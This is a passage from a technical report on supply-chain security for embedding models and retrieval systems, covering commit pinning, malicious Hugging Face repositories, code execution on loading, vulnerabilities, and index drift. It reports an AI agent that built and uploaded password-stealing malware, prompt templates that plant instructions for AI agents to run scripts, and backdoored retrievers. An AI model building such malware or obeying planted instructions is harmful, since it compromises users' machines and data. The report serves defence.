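where H is the hash function and the file tree is itself a hash, computed from the names and hashes of all the files. Large files such as weights enter the tree through a short record that contains their SHA-256 hash. Any change to the weights therefore changes the tree's hash and the commit's as well.

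A request that includes the full commit hash therefore identifies exact contents rather than just a location. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this as the first defence against re-registered names. In Hugging Face's libraries, the user gives the hash as the "revision". Without a revision, the library downloads the newest commit on the main branch.

Pinning to a branch name is not sufficient, because a branch moves to each new commit. A tag, such as "v1.0", is supposed to stay at one commit, but the repository's owner can delete it and recreate it at another. After a takeover, the attacker is the owner and can create a branch or tag with any name that users are likely to request.

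Abbreviated hashes are weak too. The hub's pages show the first seven characters, which allow 16⁷ combinations, or about 268 million. An attacker with an ordinary computer can vary a meaningless detail of a commit, such as its message, until the hash begins with the right seven characters. The full 40 characters allow about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to search this way.

Suppose the shop with the help-desk chatbot uses an embedding model from a fictional company, Northstar. Its program can request the model in two ways:

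`from_pretrained("Northstar/embed-small")`

`from_pretrained("Northstar/embed-small", revision="<full 40-character hash>")`

The shop's cloud provider starts a fresh server every night, so the program downloads the model again each time.

| What happens | Request by name | Request by name and commit |
|---|---|---|
| The shop builds its index | Original model | Original model |
| Northstar uploads a revised version | Revised model | Original model |
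| Northstar transfers the model to its new owner, Polaris, and deletes its account | Newest version from Polaris, through the redirect | Original model, through the redirect |
| A stranger registers "Northstar" and uploads another "embed-small" | The stranger's model | An error, because the commit is missing |

The request by name never fails. Over time it can deliver four different models, including the original, without the shop learning of any change. In the second row nobody has done anything wrong, but the shop now embeds questions with one version while its index holds vectors from another. In the last row the pinned request fails, which takes the chatbot offline and prompts someone to investigate. The stranger could avoid that error by uploading Northstar's original history, including the pinned commit, but the shop would then receive the original files and the stranger would gain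 nothing.

The pin has to appear in every request because programs usually fetch the model and its tokenizer (which splits text into the units the network reads) with separate commands. If only the model is pinned, the tokenizer can still change, which would change the network's input and therefore the vectors.

Some models depend on Python code in a second repository, which may need its own pin. Pinning the model to a commit hash fixes the weights and the configuration's reference to that code, but not the code itself, so the library may still fetch the newest version. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a separate setting, "code_revision", for pinning the code. It is easy to forget, and leaving the code unpinned is more dangerous than leaving the weights unpinned, because whoever controls the second repository can run commands on the user's machine.

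Even two pins cannot control what the code downloads later. The script in the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository, and every file would still have matched its hash.

### A pin keeps whatever the user chose first

Pinning a model version protects users from later changes, but it doesn't check that the pinned version is safe. Someone who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received malware with every download until Hugging Face removed it.

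*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, which found five malicious language models. In two of them, from an account called Mir2k, the publisher had hidden a program for remotely controlling Windows computers at the end of the model file, after the part that the software running the model reads. At first nothing activated the program. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), on 26 November 2026 the publisher changed the template that the software applies to each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program.

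A user who had pinned an earlier commit would not have received the command but would still have had the malware on disk. A user who requested the models by name would have received the version with the command on the next download. The two models had been downloaded 1,946 times in total by 27 November. A download does not necessarily lead to an infection, so the title's word "victims" is too strong.

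Pinning also delays repairs, because a team keeps the faulty version of a model until somebody changes the hash, even if the publisher has already corrected it. The delay usually matters little for an embedding model, since a team has to rebuild its index to adopt a new version and would want to plan that anyway. It matters more for code, where the update may fix a security vulnerability.

### Keeping an internal copy

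For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also recommend copying the whole repository to storage that the team controls, so that the program loads the model from there and never contacts the hub. A copy of an embedding model needs little storage. At four bytes per parameter, bge-m3 takes up about 2.3 gigabytes.

| Event | Pin to a full commit | Internal copy |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads a new version | The old version stays in use | The old version stays in use |
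| The publisher deletes the model | New downloads fail | The model still loads |
| An intruder alters files at the hub | The user's software notices only if it recomputes the hashes | Files copied earlier are unaffected |
| An intruder gets into the team's own storage | A fresh download is still correct | The intruder can replace the model |
| The first choice was malicious | The malicious version stays in use | The malicious version stays in use |

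The third row shows the main security advantage of keeping a copy. A pin specifies which commit to download, but the hub still supplies the files. An intruder who controls the hub's storage can send the wrong files in response to a request with the right hash, and the user can detect this only by hashing the received files and comparing the results with a list made earlier. A tampered download library could also ignore the pin, so Hugging Face's check of its published packages in July was as important as its check of the models.

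Copying the model moves the risk to the team's storage, where people may be less careful than the hub's staff. If twenty employees can overwrite the model, an attacker needs only one of their passwords. The team should limit who can write to the store. It should also keep the commit hash and the files' SHA-256 hashes somewhere else, so that it can compare the copy with the original as long as the original exists.

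Saraf and Balassiano add that a team should scan and verify a model thoroughly before copying it. But the Qwen2 imitations passed the hub's scanners, and a malware scan would find nothing in a retriever whose only fault is how it ranks passages. Teams should therefore spend more time choosing which version to copy than copying it.

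## Model files that run code when loaded

A downloaded model can also harm the machine that loads it, even before it ranks any passages. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", apparently an adapted version of a small Llama language model. The files contained no usable model but did include a program that collected passwords and keys. The security company JFrog reported the case the same day, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

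JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It tested the program on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, which published its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a real victim and could not identify the person directing the agent.

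### How a configuration file leads to code

A model repository normally includes a text file called config.json, which lists the type of network and its dimensions. The Transformers library reads this file, builds a network of that type from its own code and fills in the weights. If the library does not include the network type, the publisher can supply the code as Python files and point to them with an entry such as:

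`"auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_custom.CustomModel"}`

When a program loads the model, Transformers takes the class CustomModel from modeling_custom.py. Python must first import that file, which runs the statements in it. Those statements can read any file the user can read, or open a connection to another computer.

The trust_remote_code setting controls this step. It is off by default, which is meant to prevent Transformers from running code from the repository. Turning it on lets all of that code run without inspection or restriction. In JFrog's case, the auto_map entry pointed to the attacker's files, so the program ran before Transformers read any weights. It copied the server's environment variables, where many operators keep passwords, and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers.

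The program then uploaded what it had found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A firewall that allows connections only to Hugging Face would have allowed this upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

Many popular embedding models, such as bge-m3 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, use network types included in Transformers and do not need `trust_remote_code`. But Alibaba's gte-large-en-v1.5, which Clop and Teglia used in their experiment, came with instructions to turn it on when it was released in 2024, and so did Nomic's nomic-embed-text-v1.5. Newer versions of Transformers may have made this unnecessary for some models. An honest publisher can have a good reason to ask for the setting, so users who need such a model should read its Python files and pin those files to the commit they read.

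### Pickle and safetensors

Weight files saved with pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can run code even if the repository contains no Python files. A pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one type of instruction calls a named function with given arguments. A harmless file uses it to rebuild an array of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands. The command runs while the file is loading, so checking the loaded model is too late to prevent it.

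JFrog's first fake model carried the same program in two pickle files, so the program could run even if the user had left trust_remote_code off. PyTorch, the library that runs most of these models, has a setting called weights_only that limits which instructions a pickle file may use. The setting is on by default from version 2.6 and blocks both files. In April 2025, researchers disclosed that a specially built file could bypass an earlier version of this protection and run code with the setting on.

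*Safetensors* is a simpler format, in which a file contains a header followed by arrays of numbers. The header gives each array's name, number type, dimensions and position. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only has to copy numbers into memory. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects a file if its arrays don't exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't append a program as Mir2k did. A repository with safetensors weights can still be unsafe, because its config.json can point to Python code.

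The hub's scanners can miss even a crude pickle attack. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that was just a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. It stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times, while every scanner either reported no issue or had not yet finished. Real model weights are far larger, so the file size alone should have made users suspicious.

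Neither pickle nor safetensors helps detect a backdoor in the weights. DisarmRAG changes some numbers in a matrix but not its dimensions, so the edited model's safetensors header could be identical to the original's. Converting a backdoored pickle file to safetensors would remove any hostile code but preserve the weights, and therefore the backdoor.

### Flaws that bypassed the safeguard

In 2026, researchers found several ways to run a repository's code even when the user had left trust_remote_code off. The most serious for embedding models was probably CVE-2026-4372 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws). Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* explains how it worked:

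1. Transformers copied every field from the downloaded config.json into its own settings, including private fields that publishers were never meant to set.
2. One private field named the code for the network's attention step, in which it relates the words of a text to each other.
3. If the field contained a name of the form "owner/repository", Transformers downloaded that repository from the hub and imported its Python code without consulting trust_remote_code.

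The flaw affected Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines with the optional kernels package installed. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. The new version ignores the private field in downloaded files and requires trust_remote_code for attention code from outside an official Hugging Face account.

Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with a language model. Embedding models load through the same function, so an attacker could probably have exploited the flaw with one of those too, although Pluto did not test this. Pinning the model to a commit would have given little protection, because the pin does not apply to code in a second repository.

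Users downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times before the fix, but that figure greatly overstates the exposure because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and an attack also required the user to load a malicious model. The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying, as affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installs nearly three months later. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in one bullet point, without a severity rating, and the CVE entry appeared 81 days later.

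In July, the security company Zafran published three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one case, an attacker could change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Pinning a full commit hash should prevent this, because both requests then fetch the same version. Another variant skipped the check for models loaded from the user's own disk, so keeping an internal copy did not protect against it. Hugging Face had already fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May.

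Two other flaws in Transformers were narrower. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes one in the code that loads LightGlue, an image-matching network, and CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes the other, in a text-generation function.

| Flaw | Affected versions | What went wrong | Were embedding models exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with kernels installed | A private field led to code in another repository | Probably |
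| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers 5.2.0 | The loader overrode the user's refusal | Not genuine ones, but an attacker could label a LightGlue model as an embedding model |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | The library saved Python files to disk before asking, but did not run them | Unlikely, since they do not generate text |
| CVE-2026-44827, 45804 and 44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | The check and the loading happened at different points | Unlikely, since other libraries normally load them |

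Zafran also found a flaw in Transformers similar to those in Diffusers. Hugging Face had acknowledged it by late July, but Mascellino does not give the affected versions.

Because the safeguard has failed repeatedly, Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container without passwords or outbound internet access. But a container may not be enough. Antipov reports that after the first wave of fake Qwen2 models, the attacker published a version with a script that could break out of its container and take over the server. A separate machine that holds no credentials is safer for a first test.

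### A database that loaded the attacker's embedding model

ChromaDB is a popular database for storing and searching vectors. Its server can also run the embedding model, so a client sends the model's name and settings when it creates a collection. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, showed that an outsider could use this to take control of the server.

ChromaDB's Python server accepted any model name, let the client switch on trust_remote_code, and loaded the model before checking whether the client had logged in. An attacker without a password could therefore name a malicious model on Hugging Face. The server would download the model and run its code before rejecting the request, which would look to an administrator like a failed request.

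The flaw, CVE-2026-45829, first appeared in ChromaDB 1.0.0 and was still present in 1.5.8 when Tonglet published the findings on 18 May. Tonglet's company, HiddenLayer, found ChromaDB servers on the open internet, and 73% of them ran version 1.0.0 or later. The share at risk is probably smaller, because the standard Docker images since 1.0.0 use a Rust server that does not have the flaw. Tonglet recommends switching to that server or letting only trusted machines connect to the Python server.

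Checking the login first would keep strangers out, but a logged-in user with permission to update a collection could still run code by switching its embedding model to a malicious one. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes this second flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in versions from 0.4.17 to the latest Python release as of June 2026. The server should not accept trust_remote_code from clients, and ideally should load only models the operator has approved.

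In both cases, the attacker supplies a different model, so a team gets no protection from vetting its own embedding model, even if it pinned the right commit and read every file.

### Five malicious repositories in 3.3 million

In Düzgün's scan of the whole hub on 26 November 2026, the five malicious repositories were about one in 650,000. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads in total. All five contained GGUF files, a format for running models on a user's own computer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories held such files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

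Düzgün looked for extra bytes after the weights and for hostile instructions in the prompt template. Mir2k's two models had both, while the other three, from an account called timdedid, had only a hostile template. When a message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template added a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This attack would not work on an embedding model, which doesn't write replies or run commands.

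The scan found five malicious models among repositories that were online on one day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the 13 in JFrog's case, so five is not the total number on the hub. The fake Qwen2 repositories used a different method.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified the copy without downloading it, because Ollama's listed SHA-256 hash matched the malicious file's. Comparing hashes can therefore identify known malware under any name, as long as the file is unaltered.

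None of these reports, the latest from 29 November 2026, describes an embedding model with a confirmed backdoor in its weights. This is only weak evidence that no such models are in use, because Düzgün's scan and the hub's own scanners would both miss them, and nobody in these investigations tested how a retriever ranks passages. A backdoored retriever is also harder to notice than a program that steals passwords, which leaves traces such as new files and unexpected connections, because the retriever only returns a poor list of results.

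Attackers may still prefer hostile code because it works on anyone who loads the model, whereas most retriever backdoors also need a planted document in the victim's corpus. Hostile code can also make money quickly. Pluto Security estimated that the person behind the fake Qwen2 models earned about $5,000 in cryptocurrency in roughly two months.

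## When a changed embedding model makes an existing index useless

A change to an embedding model can ruin a search system without an attacker or hostile code. A team embeds its corpus once and may keep the vectors for years, but it embeds each question when somebody asks it. If the model changes in between, the search compares vectors from two different models. The shop that downloads its model by name every night has this problem as soon as Northstar uploads a revised version.

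### Why equal dimensions hide the fault

Suppose an index holds two passages with the vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). A question has the vector q = (0.8, 0.6), so d₁ correctly ranks first, with a similarity score of 0.8 against 0.6 for d₂.

The publisher then releases a version that rotates every vector by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The question's vector becomes (−0.6, 0.8). If the team re-embeds both passages, they become (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and d₁ still ranks first, scoring 0.8 to d₂'s 0.6. If the team keeps the old index, d₂ ranks first, scoring 0.8 to d₁'s −0.6.

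No benchmark would show a difference between the two versions, because a benchmark embeds the questions and the documents with the same model. For any rotation R,

(Rq) · (Rd) = q · d

so every score stays the same. The contrastive loss contains only these scores, which means that training doesn't favour one orientation over another. Two equally good models can therefore place the same text in unrelated directions. Real models also differ by more than a rotation.

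The software raises no error because both versions produce two numbers per text, and a dot product only requires vectors of the same length. If the new version had produced three, the search would have stopped. In the forum thread *How to query llm-graph-builder.neo4jlabs.com from python?*, a user got such an error because the question's vector had 1,536 numbers and the stored vectors had 384. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for the company's hosted models, describes gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 as incompatible, but both produce 3,072 numbers by default, so mixing their vectors would not cause this error.

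Setting a minimum score for search results can make the fault visible. If two models place texts in unrelated directions, scores between their vectors cluster around zero, with a typical size of 1/√n for vectors of n numbers. For n = 1,024, the typical size is about 0.03, and the best of a million passages would score only about 0.15. A search that rejects everything below 0.4 would therefore return nothing, which would prompt someone to investigate. Real models don't use all directions evenly, so their scores may be higher than this estimate.

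### Half-finished re-embedding

Repairing the index requires embedding the whole corpus again with the new model. If the new vectors go into the index one by one, it holds a mixture of old and new vectors until the job finishes. The table shows what happens to the rotated question (−0.6, 0.8) at each stage.

| Vectors in the index | Score of d₁ | Score of d₂ | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | −0.6 | 0.8 | d₂ (wrong) |
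| d₁ new, d₂ old | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| d₁ old, d₂ new | −0.6 | 0.6 | d₂ (wrong) |
| Both new | 0.8 | 0.6 | d₁ (right) |

With more dimensions, passages with new vectors get meaningful scores, and those with old vectors score close to zero. In the kettle example, the passage on descaling scored only 0.28 for a question about returns. If the shop has re-embedded that passage but not yet the returns policy, the descaling passage will rank above the policy. A re-embedding job that crashes halfway can leave the index in this state permanently, and tests on the re-embedded documents will still pass.

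Neo4j's *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide to the database company's memory library for AI agents, tells users to pause all searches and writes until the new vectors are complete. It also warns that going back to the old model's settings after a partial run leaves a mixture of old and new vectors, so the team has to restore a backup. Deleting and recreating the index does not help either, because the old vectors stay in the database, which builds the new index from them.

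MongoDB's *Migrate to a New Embedding Model*, which covers its Voyage AI models, describes a way to avoid the pause. The team writes the new vectors to a separate field, builds a second index on that field, and then switches queries to the new model and index at the same time. This takes more storage, but the search never compares vectors from different models.

All of this requires the team to still have the text. If it kept only the vectors, it has to find and parse the original files again before it can change models.

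### Translating new questions for an old index

Re-embedding a large corpus is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the old vectors. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, a paper from the language-processing conference EMNLP, adds a small function that converts each new question vector into the old model's space. To fit it, a team embeds a sample of its documents with the new model and minimises

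L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖g(f_new(dᵢ)) − f_old(dᵢ)‖²

where g is the function, f_old and f_new are the two models, and the sum runs over N sampled documents (20,000 in the main tests, or 2% of the corpus). Vejendla tested three forms of g:

- A rotation, g(x) = Rx. In the two-passage example, the fit would find the rotation by 90 degrees in the opposite direction, which takes (−0.6, 0.8) back to (0.8, 0.6).
- A low-rank affine map, g(x) = UVᵀx + t, where U and V are narrow matrices and t shifts every vector by the same amount.
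- A small neural network with 256 hidden units, which adds a nonlinear correction to x.

In the main test, Vejendla replaced the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with the larger all-mpnet-base-v2. Vejendla treated the ten documents the new model ranked nearest to each query as the right answers, then measured the share each method recovered from the old index, compared with full re-embedding.

| Collection | No mapping | Rotation | Low-rank map | Neural network |
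|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| DBpedia-14 | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Emotion | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Images (LAION, two versions of CLIP) | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| AG-News, old vectors from GloVe | 21.3% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

Nearly all the values in the first four rows fall within the paper's headline range of 95% to 99%. The mappings recover far less in the last row, which replaces GloVe, a much older method that averages word vectors.

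The "no mapping" column is hard to interpret. MiniLM produces 384 numbers and MPNet 768, so a direct comparison should fail with an error, and Vejendla does not explain how the two were compared. With unrelated models, a search among a million items should also find almost none of the right ten, rather than 59% to 72% of them. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much recall a team would lose after a silent change, and the loss could well be larger.

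Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reported much less favourable results for the mappings in *When the Bill Falls*. They used real search questions with human relevance judgements and compared each mapping with keeping the old model. These are their results for an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base on a million passages.

| Questions and index | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| Old model, old index | 83% |
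| New model, old index, rotation | 41% |
| New model, old index, best of five mappings | 56% |
| New model, re-embedded corpus | 88% |

Across 14 pairs of models, the rotation reached a median of 60% of the new model's recall. Zhao and colleagues compared all five mappings on 15 pairs, and in 14 of them even the best mapping did worse than keeping the old model. The exception was an upgrade between two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, where the best mapping gained less than half a percentage point.

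Part of the disagreement may come from the type of query. Vejendla's queries were whole documents, like those the mapping was fitted on, while real questions are much shorter. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also fitted mappings on questions.

Their comparison assumes that the old model is still available. If a hosted model has been switched off, a poor mapping may be better than no search. Vejendla's claim that the method can't be trained directly without the old model seems too pessimistic, since the index already contains that model's vectors. A team that kept the matching texts only has to embed a sample of them with the new model to train the mapping.

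Zhao and colleagues had better results when the old model picked 50 candidates for each question and the new model embedded and ranked them. On the same upgrade, recall stayed within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's after the system had re-embedded about 26% of the corpus. Embedding the candidates adds 31 to 187 milliseconds per question on the graphics card they used, and the old model has to keep running. The rest of the corpus still needs new vectors before a team can retire the old index.

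### Smaller changes that also move vectors

The weights can stay identical while the vectors change, because other software prepares the text and processes the network's output.

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits the text into different units, so the network receives different input |
| Pooling | Combines the network's vectors for the separate units into one vector in a different way |
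| Query or document prefix | Adds, removes or rewrites an instruction in front of the text |
| Normalisation | Scales vectors to length 1, or stops doing so |
| Quantization | Stores weights or vectors with less precision |

Cloudflare's *bge-base-en-v1.5*, the documentation for a hosted copy of a BAAI model, describes two pooling options. "Mean" averages the vectors of all the tokens, while "cls" takes only the vector of a marker at the start. Cloudflare recommends "cls" as more accurate but warns that its vectors are incompatible with those from "mean". It kept "mean" as the default so that existing indexes would continue to work. If a provider changed the default to "cls", new query vectors would be incompatible with the existing indexes of customers who had never set the option.

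Prefixes are easy to get wrong because questions and documents often need different ones. For gemini-embedding-2, Google recommends putting a task description before a question and a title field before a document. The older gemini-embedding-001 takes the task as a separate parameter, which the newer model does not support. Voyage AI's service adds a prefix based on whether the code labels the text as a query or a document, so changing the label changes the vectors.

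Missing normalisation matters only if the search uses the plain dot product, which favours long vectors. If d₂ in the two-passage example had the same direction but length 1.5, it would score 0.9 against q and rank above d₁. With cosine similarity, d₁ would still rank first. Google normalises shortened vectors automatically for gemini-embedding-2 but leaves this to the user for gemini-embedding-001.

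Quantization usually does less damage than changing the model because it rounds the numbers in each vector instead of reorienting the space, but it can reorder results with similar scores. MongoDB's automated service re-embeds the corpus whenever a user changes the quantization setting.

A model may also keep the same name after further training, which is a larger change. In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2026) study retrievers that continue to learn from new data, and look for ways to keep the retrievers' question vectors compatible with an index built before the training.

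### What providers promise

A team that uses a hosted model sends text to the provider's server and gets vectors back. It can't keep a copy of the model, so it depends on the provider's policy.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Programs can check a model's "shutdown_date" field. OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements in November 2026 contained no embedding model.

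That spring, OpenAI emailed customers a list of models it planned to shut down that included text-embedding-3-small by mistake, then withdrew the entry. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's head of developer experience, Romain Huet, wrote in April that the company was not deprecating the model. In the meantime, a developer had asked OpenAI to publish the weights, in the thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, because switching models would mean re-embedding an entire history.

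Google has retired several embedding models. Google Cloud's list shows that textembedding-gecko@003 lasted about 17 months, from December 2023 to May 2025. Its successor, text-embedding-004, lasted about 21 months, until 14 January 2026, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Google text-embedding-004*. Anyone who builds an index on a hosted model should therefore plan to re-embed it eventually.

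Requests to the retired text-embedding-004 failed with a 404 error, as users reported in *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*. This is inconvenient but safe, because an error is easy to distinguish from a search result.

Redirecting an old name to a new model is riskier. Google does this with its chat models. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements. On 6 November, Google also redirected an embedding model, gemini-embedding-2-preview, to gemini-embedding-2. That redirect was harmless if, as Google states, both models use the same embedding space. Redirecting gemini-embedding-001 in the same way would make every index built with it useless, and would produce no error because the dimensions match. Google still offers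 that model and tells users who upgrade to re-embed everything.

Compatibility has to be checked for each pair of models.

| Change of model | What the provider states |
|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 to gemini-embedding-2 | Incompatible, so users must re-embed all data |
| gemini-embedding-2-preview to gemini-embedding-2 | Same embedding space, no re-embedding needed |
| An older Voyage AI model to a newer one | Users should always re-embed, even if the dimensions match |
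| One voyage-4 model to another | Compatible, but Voyage AI still recommends re-embedding |

There seems to be no confirmed case of a large provider silently changing an embedding model behind a stable name. In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?*, a user reported quite different results for short English phrases between 26 and 29 March 2026 and asked how to pin a version. A reply denied that the model had changed and suggested checking the user's own code for changes. Neither side could prove its case without stored vectors from before 26 March. *The Embedding Deprecation That Halved Your Retrieval Recall Without a Deploy* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post, describes such an incident but does not name the provider, so it is better evidence of engineers' concern than of an actual silent change.

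### What vector databases check

A database receives embeddings as lists of numbers, and nothing in them identifies the model that produced them. When Neo4j's library connects, it compares the expected dimensions with those of the existing indexes and raises an error if they differ. As the guide states, "Validation compares dimensions, not model identity or every stored vector." The library skips even this check if the server does not recognise the command that lists the indexes, so a successful connection does not confirm that the dimensions match.

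Similarly, Honcho, which stores memories for AI agents, won't start if the embedding dimensions are wrong, but its documentation makes the operator responsible for keeping the same model.

Checking vector length catches many accidental substitutions, such as a model that outputs vectors of 1,536 numbers in place of one that outputs 384. It would miss all the tampered retrievers from the earlier experiments, because editing or fine-tuning a model does not change the length of its vectors. To detect a different model with the same vector length, the team has to store more information when it builds the index.

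### An index manifest

A manifest is a small file that records how a team made its index. Before searching, the program compares the manifest with the model and settings it is about to use, and stops if they differ. The shop's manifest could look like this.

| Field | Example entry | When it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, full commit hash and SHA-256 of the weights | Questions and new documents |
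| Tokenizer | SHA-256 of its files | Questions and new documents |
| Pooling and normalisation | Mean, length 1 | Questions and new documents |
| Prefixes | One for questions, one for documents | Each for its own kind of text |
| Vector format | 1,024 numbers, 32 bits each | Questions and new documents |
| Parser and splitter | Names, versions and passage length | New documents only |

A typed question never passes through the parser, so the parser's version does not need to match at query time. But an upgraded parser may extract a table differently, so documents added after the upgrade can have vectors that differ from those of older copies of the same text. The team can use the manifest to see which documents to reprocess.

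One manifest for the whole index is enough if every vector was made the same way. The program also needs a model identifier on each vector to detect a half-finished re-embedding. tianpan.co recommends refusing to store any vector without an identifier, or to compare a question's vector with document vectors that have a different one.

Zhao and colleagues kept a similar record in their experiments, fixing each model's prompt, pooling, revision, end-of-text marker, and the side on which the software pads short texts. Some of these settings may be library defaults, which a team might not think to write down. Recording the library's version as well covers them.

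Ready-made tools exist, though at least one, a package on PyPI (the public index of Python software), is only at version 0.1. It stores the embedding model's name, version, dimensions and normalisation, and can either raise an error or print a warning when these don't match the model in use. A warning is a poor choice for an unattended chatbot because nobody will read it.

The team should sign the manifest or store it separately from the model. With a hosted model, the only identifier may be a name such as "text-embedding-3-small", which would still match the manifest if the provider changed the weights.

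### Reference texts

The second defence tests the vectors themselves. tianpan.co suggests choosing 20 to 50 fixed texts, storing their vectors when the team builds the index, and embedding one of them again alongside a sample of live requests. The program raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between that text's stored and new vectors falls below about 0.9999.

In the two-passage example, the rotation moves every vector by 90 degrees, so the similarity drops from 1 to 0 and a single reference text is enough. A similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees. For vectors of length 1, the change in a text's score against any stored passage is at most

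|q′ · d − q · d| ≤ ‖q′ − q‖ = √(2 − 2 · 0.9999) ≈ 0.014

where q and q′ are its old and new vectors. A change of 0.014 could swap two nearly tied passages, but it could not lift the refunds passage (0.80) above the returns policy (0.96). The threshold leaves room for small rounding differences between machines.

An index may still be usable after a failed check. Quantization may push the similarity below 0.9999 but leave nearly all rankings intact. The team can then run a fixed set of questions through both versions and count how many results the two versions share. The PyPI package also offers this comparison.

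Each reference text should be embedded twice, once as a question and once as a document, because a wrong prefix may affect only one of the two. The backdoor by Clop and Teglia also changes only the network that embeds questions, so reference questions might not match even though reference documents would match perfectly.

The bound on the score applies only to the texts the team tested. A narrow edit such as DisarmRAG's keeps the vectors of ordinary questions in place and mainly moves the vector of the attacker's own instruction, which no defender would have on the list. A list of 50 texts is even less likely than a large benchmark to include a question the attacker chose. An attacker who knows the reference texts can also train the model to keep their vectors unchanged, so the team should not publish them.

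Reference vectors, like a pinned version, are tied to the model the team started with, so if that model already had a backdoor, it will pass every later check against them.

If a team runs the model on its own server, hashing the weights is a stronger check than comparing vectors, because any edit to the weights changes the hash. Reference texts are still useful there, since a new library version can change the pooling or the tokenizer without changing the weights. With a hosted model, the user has no files to hash, so comparing vectors is the only direct way to notice a change. A team without reference vectors can start by re-embedding 50 passages from its index and comparing the results with the stored vectors. It will also need vectors for some questions, which most systems don't keep.

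If the check fails on a hosted model, the team usually can't go back to the old version, because only the provider has it. The team can switch to BM25, which needs no vectors, until it has embedded the corpus again.

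## When parsers read a different document from the one people see

An embedding model can only represent the text it receives, so checking its weights and vectors will not reveal that the parser misread a file. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) measured how parsers misread Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In one example, a budget spreadsheet stores 1,000,000 in a cell with a number format that makes Excel show amounts in thousands, so a person who opens the file sees $1,000. Microsoft's parser markitdown ignores the format and outputs 1,000,000, so an index built from its output would contain a budget a thousand times larger than the one on the screen.

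### What a parser has to decide

A modern Office file is a ZIP archive of XML files, which hold the text, the formatting and the links between them. Li describes three decisions a parser makes when it turns these files into plain text.

The parser first selects what to read. Word stores footers separately from the body of a document, so a parser that reads only the body will miss them. A parser can also read content that people don't see, such as a hidden row in Excel.

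The parser then interprets the values. In the budget example, it can output the number stored in the cell or apply the number format first, and both results come from the same valid file.

Finally, the parser puts the text in order. A slide is a set of text boxes with coordinates, and the file format does not define which box comes first. People usually read a slide row by row, but a parser may follow the order in which the boxes appear in the file.

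### How Li tested ten parsers

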